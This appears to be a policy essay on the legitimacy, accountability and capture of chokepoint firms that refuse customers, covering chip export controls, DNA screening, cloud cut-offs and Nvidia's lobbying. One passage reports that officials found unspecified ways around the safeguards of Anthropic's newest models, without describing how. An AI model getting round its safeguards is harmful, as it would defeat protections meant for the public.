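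These cases show that owning a bottleneck can give a business public obligations. But they don't fully support the argument, because the court said that the legislature could regulate the warehouse owners, not that the owners had to stop trading until the public authorised them. A chokepoint gives the public a good reason to make the rules, but that doesn't mean the firm can't make decisions in the meantime.

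The premise is also too broad, since a firm that turns away a customer for not paying is not governing anyone. It is most plausible when a firm refuses customers under a general rule about who they are or what they do, and those customers have no real substitute for what it sells. EUV machines and TSMC's newest processes fit this description, but an individual DNA company hardly does.

An emergency can justify a firm in exercising public power without consent, and perhaps a very good result can too. Suppose a DNA company had received an order for the complete smallpox genome in 2003, a year before Congress made it a crime to synthesise the virus without permission. No legislature had told the company to refuse, but hardly anyone would say it should have filled the order.

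However, an emergency justifies a firm in deciding only the obvious case, and only until a public body has had time to act, which is much less than a standing rule. The DNA consortium could fairly make this argument in 2009, when the government had not yet published any guidance. The argument is weaker after 17 years, although much of the blame lies with governments that could have legislated. A firm that appeals to results also needs independent evidence, and there is little of it for most of these rules.

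A deeper difficulty with the premise is deciding who is "subject" to the decision. A rejected laboratory clearly is. But if the company fills a dangerous order, the people who might catch the disease are affected too, and they did not authorise the sale. The company has to accept or refuse each order, and either choice affects people who had no say, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out selling as well as refusing. The premise works better as a demand that a public body make the general rule as soon as it can.

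TSMC and the cloud providers can argue that a legislature has authorised them, because they are carrying out the law. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, BIS wrote rules under it, and companies apply those rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding, and few passengers think an airline needs its own democratic mandate to check a passport. Banks must keep records and stop illicit payments.

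Government instructions are a good justification for a firm's decisions, but only as far as those instructions go. A legislature that orders a company to be careful has not approved everything the company does out of caution. An airline clerk compares a name with a document, whereas a foundry must judge for itself whether a start-up has explained a warning sign well enough. TSMC's reported limits on memory and packaging for Chinese customers of its older processes may also go further than the law requires.

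Informal pressure is harder to justify than a law or a company's own choice. If an official privately asks a firm to stop a shipment, as American officials reportedly asked ASML in 2023, the legislature has not approved the request, and the firm can say it had little choice. Broeders and colleagues expect relations between states and companies to become more secretive as governments make more use of economic pressure. They cite the political scientist Swati Srivastava, who argues that drawing a sharp line between public and private hides how often states exercise sovereign power through private parties.

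The overall argument is that chokepoint firms have a weaker right to screen where they rely on their own judgement, and that this right weakens further the longer a government leaves them to do so. It does not follow that they must stop screening.

### Foreign users who have no vote

Even a clear American statute raises a problem, because many of the people it affects cannot vote in American elections. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, note that the October 2022 export controls applied to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world. They also cite an estimate that TSMC makes 70 per cent of the chips used in China. An American order to TSMC can therefore affect a vast number of people who had no say in it.

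The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state which uses force to control its borders owes a democratic justification to the foreigners it keeps out. David Miller replied that preventing someone from doing one particular thing is not coercion if the person still has enough other good options. They were writing about migration, but Miller's reply depends on the availability of other options, which is what a chokepoint takes away. A company that cannot buy one brand of server still has good options, but a company that cannot buy any leading-edge processor may not.

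The strength of a foreign state's claim also depends on what it is regulating. The United States has a strong claim to decide what leaves its territory, but a weaker one when a Malaysian data centre wants to rent processors to a Chinese-owned company, or when a Dutch company wants to repair a machine in China. Both transactions take place outside the United States, and US authority over them rests on the American technology in the product.

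A foreign government can supply some of the missing legitimacy by adopting the rule as its own. When the Netherlands put two older models of ASML machine on its control list in 2024, Dutch voters could hold their own government responsible for the restriction. But a government's consent confers less legitimacy when it is given under threat, as it would be if the government adopted American limits the day before the MATCH Act's deadline.

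No procedure of this kind will win over China, whose companies are the main target. A state does not normally need an adversary's permission to withhold something that might be used against it, so the justification has to be security. That reasoning does not extend easily to honest companies in Malaysia or Singapore, which face extra checks because others have smuggled chips through their countries.

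Foreigners have an indirect voice in American policy. Bradford and colleagues argue that commercial and political pressure at home restrains each side in the contest over chips. American sellers lose money when they cannot serve foreign customers, and those customers may benefit when the sellers lobby for looser rules. But the sellers represent their customers' interests only when they share them. American cloud companies, for example, have no reason to complain that their Malaysian competitors need licences.

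Good results may be a better basis for binding foreigners, but this argument is stronger for DNA than for chips. An epidemic could kill people in any country, so a Brazilian laboratory that must answer a supplier's questions gets some protection in return. Chip controls are partly meant to keep one group of countries ahead of another, and a Brazilian company may see little benefit in that. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight through cloud providers will last only if it addresses the concerns of governments outside the United States, and they warn that AI developers may otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

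### One list, four operators

In a thought experiment that helps separate these issues, 200 companies are on a list of those that may not buy a certain AI processor. One is a small robotics company in Malaysia, listed because its main investor also funds a Chinese arms maker. The names stay the same in every version, and only the operator of the list and the state of the market change.

| Who runs the list | Who set the test | Who chose the names | Can the company buy an equivalent? |
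|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry | The legislature | Officials | No |
| A firm under a statute | The legislature | The firm | No |
| A firm on its own motion | The firm | The firm | No |
| One of ten competing suppliers | The firm | The firm | Yes, from nine others |

If a ministry runs the list, voters can remove the government responsible for it. The Malaysian company has no vote in that country, but its own government can raise the matter with that government, as the Dutch did when they sent a delegation to Washington.

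When a firm runs the list under a statute, the legislature has approved the test, but no official has reviewed this company. The person who decided that the investor's links were too close works for a business that gains or loses money from the decision. The Malaysian government can complain about the statute, but the ministry can reply that it did not choose the company.

If the firm acts on its own initiative, nobody outside it has approved even the test. It could drop the rule next week or waive it for a large customer. The Malaysian company's one gain is that the law no longer forbids anyone to sell to it, but this is useless while there is only one supplier.

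If the firm were one of ten competing suppliers, it would have no more authority than before, but most of the objection would disappear because the company could order from someone else. The list would also lose most of its effect. A lack of alternatives makes a private refusal both effective and hard to justify. If the other nine suppliers adopted the list, the problem would return, and it would be harder to say who was responsible.

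In the first three versions, the same 200 companies go without the processor, so somebody who cares only about results should find these versions equally acceptable. Most people probably would not, although part of their unease may be a fear that the firm's list would get worse over time. Even if the firm could guarantee that it would never change the list, the Malaysian company could still object that nobody had given the firm the job, and that objection is about authorisation alone.

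### What the US government may hand to private parties

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law, the federal government may not give a private party governmental authority without supervising its use of that authority (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026).

The private nondelegation doctrine comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A federal law let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours that bound the other mines in their districts. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. The court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

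Congress amended the law, and in 1940 the court approved a different part of it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers could now propose minimum prices, but they were subordinate to a federal commission that could approve, reject or change the proposals.

The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private non-profit runs the fund and estimates its costs and the telephone companies' revenue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set each company's payment, which was 25.2 per cent of the relevant revenue for the first quarter of 2022. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can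 revise its estimates.

The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped these figures. The court answered that the agency's approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". If the FCC takes no action within 14 days, the figures count as approved. Under the ruling, an agency must therefore have the final say, but it need not closely examine what it approves. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but, according to Oyez, doubted that the doctrine is an independent constitutional principle.

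Lower courts still disagree about whether a private body can enforce a law under government oversight. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, investigates and fines people in horse racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the law that gives the Authority these powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It reasoned that the FTC has the final say because it can review penalties and could require the Authority, by rule, to ask permission first. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. It objected that a penalty normally takes effect before the FTC reviews it, so a person might settle just to avoid further trouble. The Congressional Research Service reported in September that both sides' petitions to the Supreme Court were pending.

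The doctrine behind the Fifth Circuit's concern applies only if the government has handed over governmental power, and a duty to screen customers restricts a foundry's freedom without giving it new power over others. Screening does resemble the arrangement that troubled the court, because when TSMC turns away a customer, the refusal takes effect at once and BIS may never hear of it. But the Horseracing Authority can fine people and sue them, while a foundry can only decline to sell its own services, which it could do before any rule existed. A customer who dislikes the foundry's questions can leave without a penalty.

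A court would therefore probably uphold ordinary screening duties, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on this. The foundry rule raises a harder case because it lets an approved packaging company certify that another company's chip is below the transistor limit, which changes how the law treats that chip. But BIS chooses the approved companies and sets the limit, and officials can check the number on the certificate, so the packagers look more like the coal boards of 1940 than the producers of 1936.

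Congress would run into legal trouble if it ordered every DNA company to obey whatever protocol the gene synthesis consortium adopted, because small suppliers would have to follow rules written by larger competitors, like the small mines in *Carter Coal*. A law could avoid this by letting the consortium propose standards and a public agency approve them. The November 2026 policy goes further, since NIST sets the screening standards itself.

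Foreign customers face another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a designer in Singapore could hardly rely on due process as the small coal producers did.

The doctrine also does not cover the rules with the weakest public authority, those a firm makes on its own. If Congress had told Nvidia to decide how much business cloud providers could do with Chinese companies, a court could ask whether a public agency supervised the decision. But as far as anyone knows, Nvidia chose the 51 per cent limit itself, so there is no delegation for a court to strike down.

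## Accountability: who can question or overturn a refusal

A cloud provider that thinks Nvidia has applied its unwritten 51 per cent rule unfairly can complain only to Nvidia. By contrast, a company refused an American export licence can appeal to a senior official, who must explain the decision even if the appeal fails.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences range from a fine to bad publicity. The forum need not impose consequences itself. An ombudsman can often only publish a finding and leave it to parliament to act.

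By this definition, publishing information does not make a company accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting people in advance does not either, because accountability concerns what the company has already done. Even if Nvidia published its rule and invited comments, a provider that lost its supply would have nowhere to appeal.

Accountability is also separate from legitimacy. Congress authorised BIS to decide on export licences but exempted those decisions from the law under which courts normally review federal agencies, so BIS rarely has to defend them to a judge. No legislature asked Microsoft to judge how Israel's military uses its cloud, yet journalists, employees and investors closely examined the company's decision.

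### The possible forums

BIS knows a great deal about sales of controlled goods, and it can fine a seller or take away its right to export. It knows much less about refusals. A foundry's quarterly reports list the chips it sold to certain designers, not the customers it turned away. Refusing an honest customer breaks no export rule, so BIS could not penalize the firm even if it found out.

A court can make a company hand over internal documents, but a refused customer first needs a legal claim. A cloud customer can sue for breach of contract, although the provider wrote the contract and usually reserved broad rights to suspend service. A company whose first order TSMC rejects normally has no contract, and American competition law seldom obliges even a monopolist to sell. The statute behind most American sanctions also protects firms from liability for what they do in good faith to comply.

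Legislatures can question executives in public, as the Senate Banking Committee did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and they can change the law. Congressional committees can also obtain licence applications that BIS keeps from the public. But legislators rarely take up individual refusals, and a foreign customer has no elected representative there to ask for help.

Shareholders can vote against directors, but they see few individual decisions, and they have more reason to worry that the firm refuses too few customers than too many. A smuggling scandal lowers the share price, but hardly any investor would notice if a small designer in Penang did not get its chips.

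The refused customer knows its own business best and is often the first to recognise a mistake. Its usual way to penalise the provider is to leave. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not have a business for long (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This is a good reason to expect cloud providers to treat big customers carefully, but it is less reassuring for customers who cannot easily move. Large datasets take a long time to transfer, and providers charge fees for taking data out (Ramzanali, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, 2025).

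Foreign governments can regulate companies that do business on their territory. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. The law would then require both companies to let customers switch providers without artificial obstacles. This would make it easier for customers to leave, but it would not give them a new right to challenge a suspension.

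### What a licence applicant can demand

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy a server that contains controlled chips. If the seller applies for a licence and BIS intends to refuse, the export regulations require BIS to write to the applicant first, giving the legal basis for the refusal, reasons as specific as security allows, and any changes that would make the sale acceptable. If the seller turns the company down without applying, the company cannot demand any of this.

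| | Applicant for a US export licence | Customer whom a firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing, before the refusal becomes final | Whatever the contract provides, and often nothing for a new customer |
| Reasons | Legal basis and specific grounds, within the limits of security | Generally none |
| Chance to reply | 20 days | Only if the firm allows it |
| Appeal | To the under secretary who heads BIS, within 45 days | None outside the firm without a legal claim |
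| Time limit for the decision | Normally 90 days, unless the case goes to the president | None |

Applicants refused a US export licence have a weak right of appeal, because the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hears appeals against the bureau's own decisions and courts seldom review the result. The applicant is also usually the seller, which may not value one customer enough to appeal. Dutch law gives applicants stronger rights. If the government refused ASML a licence, the company could lodge an objection within six weeks and then go to court.

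The law requires some private firms to explain their refusals. American lenders must tell applicants why they refused them credit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting company to give its reasons when it closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Neither the United States nor the EU imposes a general duty of this kind on companies that sell chips or DNA.

### The prosecutor's email

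In February 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned, and the order barred American companies from providing him with services. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

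Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended Khan's account, and that the company said it had decided this in consultation with the court. In February 2026, Milward told the British MPs that the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's". Microsoft then apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the evidence, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and repeated that it had never suspended services to the court.

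Smith's denial and the newspaper's report can both be true, because Microsoft could keep serving the court while Khan lost his account. Most likely, Microsoft concluded that it could no longer serve Khan and told the court, and one of them then switched off his account. Even if the court switched it off, it is unlikely to have done so without the sanctions.

Khan was unlikely to win a claim against Microsoft, given the protection for companies that comply with sanctions in good faith. He could ask the US Treasury to remove him from the sanctions list, or sue the government. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges have sued over their own sanctions.

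The British MPs could not overturn the suspension, but their questions led Microsoft to correct its story, as an ombudsman's might. The British government asked less, and told the House of Lords in June 2025 that it had not discussed the suspension with Microsoft (Parallel Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2025)). A month later it declined to comment, on the grounds that Microsoft had denied blocking the account (Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025)).

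The International Criminal Court decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). It completed the move in 2026.

### An Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft (2025) had already conducted a review after complaints from employees and the public. It had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the news report, it promised an urgent second review and said it would publish the findings.

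On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. No government is known to have asked for this. Microsoft cited its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers found support for parts of the newspaper's story in Microsoft's business records, including financial accounts and internal messages. They did not read the customer's data.

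The press and Microsoft's employees served as informal forums here, and they got an explanation and a change of policy. But such forums are unreliable. The first review found nothing wrong, and there might never have been a second without the newspaper's sources. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded could not make Microsoft disclose anything.

The defence ministry had no outside body to appeal to either, but it could switch providers. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out within days of the story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's other Israeli military contracts continued. In December 2025, a group of lawyers and human rights organisations warned the company that those contracts could expose it to civil and criminal liability, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil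 and criminal liability*. The same month, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well it checks for human rights abuses by customers.

### An Indian refinery

Nayara Energy, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a 49 per cent stake, runs a large oil refinery in western India. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts.

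Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that the company had suspended services without notice based on its own reading of EU sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, when the court took up the case, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

No official is known to have asked Microsoft to cut off Nayara, an Indian company. Microsoft may have had a genuine legal worry, because its European subsidiaries have to obey EU sanctions, but no judge decided whether that justified cutting off service in India. Nayara could separately challenge its sanctions listing in the EU's courts, but that would have taken far longer. Nayara got its email back within about a week because it had a contract, a local court with jurisdiction over Microsoft's Indian business, and the money to sue at once.

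### Later cut-offs

Sanctions can also make many companies separately drop the same person. Whittaker (2026), in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*, describes how Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the ICC, lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her. Persuading one of these companies to reverse its decision would not have restored her access to the others' services.

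On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The Treasury allowed 180 days for activities that keep the court running and separately exempted information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). These terms are public, so a software company can read what it may still supply.

A company may also refuse service because it fears sanctions, and that fear has no published limits. ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, stopped working for the International Criminal Court in September, before the sanctions existed, as CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports. The court therefore had no American order to contest. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially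 devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, found it unclear whether the statute would protect the court, which is an international body rather than a European one.

The US government used export control more directly in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the company released them. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and that the government did not give the company specific details of its security concern. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

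Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Puls Biznesu's *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec* (2026) later described the interruption as short and without losses, though it had exposed how much German businesses depend on Washington. Anthropic knew who had given the order and could argue with them, but its customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover, could do little except wait.

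Other cut-offs may be mistakes. The software-hosting company Railway said Google Cloud wrongly suspended its account without warning, causing a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

### Why the US Constitution rarely helps

Whether customers have a constitutional right to contest a utility shutoff can depend on who owns the utility. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how they could dispute a bill before it disconnected them, because the Constitution forbids the government to take away such a service without due process.

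In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman made a similar complaint about a private electricity company. The state regulated the company closely and may have given it a monopoly, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because the company itself had decided to disconnect her. Controlling a chokepoint therefore does not subject a firm to the Constitution's limits on government.

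Constitutional limits on government can apply to a private decision when the government is responsible for it. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), officials must have coerced the private party or encouraged it so strongly that the law treats the choice as the government's. In that case, patients sued over nursing homes' decisions to move them to cheaper care. State rules required the homes to assess whether patients needed to be there, but the homes made the decisions using their own medical judgement, so the patients lost.

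A foundry that rejects a designer under BIS's rules is in much the same position as the nursing homes, because the government requires the assessment but the company decides the outcome. A government that leaves more of the judgement to the company therefore makes it harder for the customer to bring a constitutional claim.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may also obtain through requests what they could not lawfully order. The Supreme Court set a limit on this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the NRA and other gun groups. Her department was also investigating NRA-endorsed insurance policies that broke state law. The NRA alleged that Vullo had privately offered Lloyd's, the insurance market, leniency on other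 violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

The court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vullo could criticise the NRA, urge companies to avoid it, and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten to use her powers against a company to punish the NRA's views. Courts tell persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

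An export official who asks a chipmaker to drop a customer plainly has power over the chipmaker, but the customer can use *Vullo* only if the official wants to punish it for its speech. A robotics company that loses its supply because an investor looks suspicious has no such claim. Foreign organisations operating abroad cannot rely on the First Amendment, so the Chinese chipmakers whose shipments ASML reportedly cancelled at American request could not have used *Vullo*.

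Proof is another obstacle. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court rejected a suit by people who said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. They had not shown a clear enough link between the officials' messages and the removals, since the companies also had their own reasons to remove posts. A customer who never learns that an official phoned the company will find such a link even harder to prove. Even the NRA gained little. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

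### Secrecy and speed

Officials and companies can reply that a detailed explanation of a refusal may expose an informant or teach a smuggler which warning sign to avoid next time. Delay can also do harm. Nobody can recall a chip once smugglers have it, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings weeks before Microsoft acted.

These are good reasons to withhold some details or to act before hearing the customer, but not to rule out any review of the decision. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned American company to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. The government could keep the classified evidence secret, and the court did not question the president's judgement about the danger.

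A similar compromise is needed when a firm must act quickly. A cloud provider may have to suspend an account within minutes if the account seems to be attacking other computers, but someone can review the suspension the next day.

Neither argument explains much about the Khan or Nayara cases. Both sets of sanctions were public, and Khan lost his email after the order had been in force for some time. The argument for secrecy is stronger in Anthropic's case, since publicly describing how to get around the safeguards would have helped people do it. But officials could have described the problem to Anthropic in confidence, and a company cannot fix a problem, or show that the government is wrong about it, without knowing what it is.

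DNA synthesis companies probably have the best case for not telling customers why they refused an order, because someone who knows which part of a sequence was flagged can try to disguise it. But a company could still tell a laboratory that it refused the order on security grounds, and say what evidence of legitimate research might reverse the decision.

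## Capture: whose interests shape the rules

An appeal can correct a decision that breaks a rule, but it does little for a customer when the rule itself favours somebody else. Capture means bending a rule or its enforcement away from its public purpose and towards a private interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors. A costly licence, for instance, is a bigger obstacle to a newcomer than to a firm that already has one. Other industries use their influence to weaken rules they dislike.

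Capture can happen in more ways at chokepoint firms than in most industries, because governments regulate these firms and the firms regulate their customers. Nvidia can lobby to loosen an export control, and the government can use the same control to raise money from Nvidia. A customer may get past Nvidia's checks by winning over someone at the company. Established firms may also support security rules that have the side effect of hurting their smaller rivals.

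### Carpenter and Moss's test

Almost every rule benefits some company, so a benefit alone is weak evidence of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had often been too quick to infer capture from the fact that an industry gained. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly turns the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to show:

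1. what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute;
2. that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest;
3. that the industry wanted the change and did something that could plausibly have caused at least part of it.

Lobbying shows only that a company tried to influence the rules. It may lobby and lose, or it may lobby for something the public needs, as DNA manufacturers arguably do when they ask for mandatory screening.

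Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, which makes a useful rule less useful. A government should probably scrap a strongly captured rule, but a weakly captured one is worth repairing.

For chips, it is hard to say what the public interest requires. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs officials to keep goods from strengthening hostile armies, but also to preserve American technological leadership, which it links to success in world markets. People who want to sell China more chips and people who want to sell it none can therefore both cite the statute. A workable starting point is to compare a decision with the government's previous judgement. If officials treated a sale as dangerous one year and allowed it the next, they should be able to explain what changed.

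### What Nvidia's lobbying achieved

Nvidia has worked hard to keep access to Chinese buyers. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The association represents many chip companies, so the campaign was not Nvidia's alone.

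In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The lobbying effort cost about 0.2 per cent of that charge.

Nvidia's record in Washington since the start of 2025 is mixed, but it won most of the early contests.

| Measure | What Nvidia wanted | What happened |
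|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide limits on AI chip exports that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 | Repeal | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Permission to sell | The government agreed that summer to grant licences |
| GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Defeat | Congress left it out of the defence law of December 2025 |
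| Default refusal of licences to sell the H200 in China | Permission to sell | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Chip provisions in the defence bill for 2027 | Removal or softer terms | Still pending in early December 2026 |

Nvidia's influence is hard to prove from what happens in Congress, because the great majority of bills fail regardless of who opposes them. The bills now before Congress have also survived considerable opposition. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes measures that would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

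One of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review sales of AI chips to China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers added it to the defence bill in July, and that Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Nvidia was therefore already struggling to contain the bills when a scandal broke about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lawmakers and advocates said the scandal made the bills more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

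Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, perhaps to weaken the case for a law, or perhaps just to do what lawmakers asked.

The executive branch's decisions are better evidence of influence than the fate of bills. In April 2025 the government considered the H20, a chip with fast memory and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, risky enough to need a licence. Nine months later, it was willing to consider licences for the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times as high.

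The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that made the change, briefly justifies it by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but its conditions are more substantial. Exports must not delay any American customer's order, and Nvidia may ship at most half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before export. Officials therefore adopted part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed, while granting Nvidia the access to China it wanted.

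These conditions limit China's share of the supply, but they do not explain why a much more powerful chip had become safer to sell. BIS also issued the rule without first inviting public comments, which export law allows, so there is no public file showing which companies asked for what.

### Huang and the president

Huang has had unusually good access to President Trump. He met Trump shortly before the government changed course on the H20 in July 2025, and again a few days before it announced its H200 decision that December. The timing suggests that the meetings influenced the decisions, but it is weak evidence, because a chief executive who meets the president often is likely to have met him shortly before any given decision.

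The closeness was clearer when Huang stepped down on 12 November 2026 over his personal relationships and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice in the interval. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to give Nvidia's board assurances about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

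The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang and said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). A board has good reason to ask the government about security risks, because the government has intelligence that no company can collect. But the administration that vouched for Huang also decides which chips Nvidia may export, so Nvidia has a reason to please it. The US president also publicly supported Huang, which gives the administration a stake in having been right about him.

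Other reasons for the export decisions have little to do with favours. Huang argues that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it, because otherwise Chinese firms will take the market. Chinese suppliers have since taken more than half of their home market, which lends his argument some support, although China's own efforts to replace American chips also contributed.

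Trade diplomacy is another possible explanation. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the easing on the H200 to Trump's October 2025 meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American innovators. The January rule fits that description in one respect, since the newer Blackwell chips remained above its limits.

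### A government share of the sales

The government also got a share of the revenue from these decisions. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, which for Nvidia meant the H20. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. The share was 25 per cent when Trump announced the H200 decision in December. He called this payment a tariff, according to ABC News.

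Critics objected that the government had put a price on a security rule. They argued that the payment did not reduce any danger the H20 posed, and that it was just a tax if the chip was harmless and needed no control. John Moolenaar, of the House committee on China, warned against giving the government an incentive to license sales that would improve China's AI.

The government has a financial incentive to approve Nvidia's sales. If the company applies to sell $1 billion worth of H200s, the Treasury receives $250 million only if the sale is approved. Fines for smuggling instead reward the government for catching forbidden sales.

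The payment looks more like a negotiated price than a pollution tax, though the tax comparison is its most respectable defence. Economists often prefer a charge to a ban when an activity is both useful and harmful, because the charge discourages the least valuable uses and compensates the public for the rest. Such a charge is supposed to reflect the damage, but nobody has published a calculation that links 15 or 25 per cent to the risk from a chip, and the rate fell from 20 to 15 per cent during a conversation. The money would also be poor compensation if the chips strengthened a rival's army.

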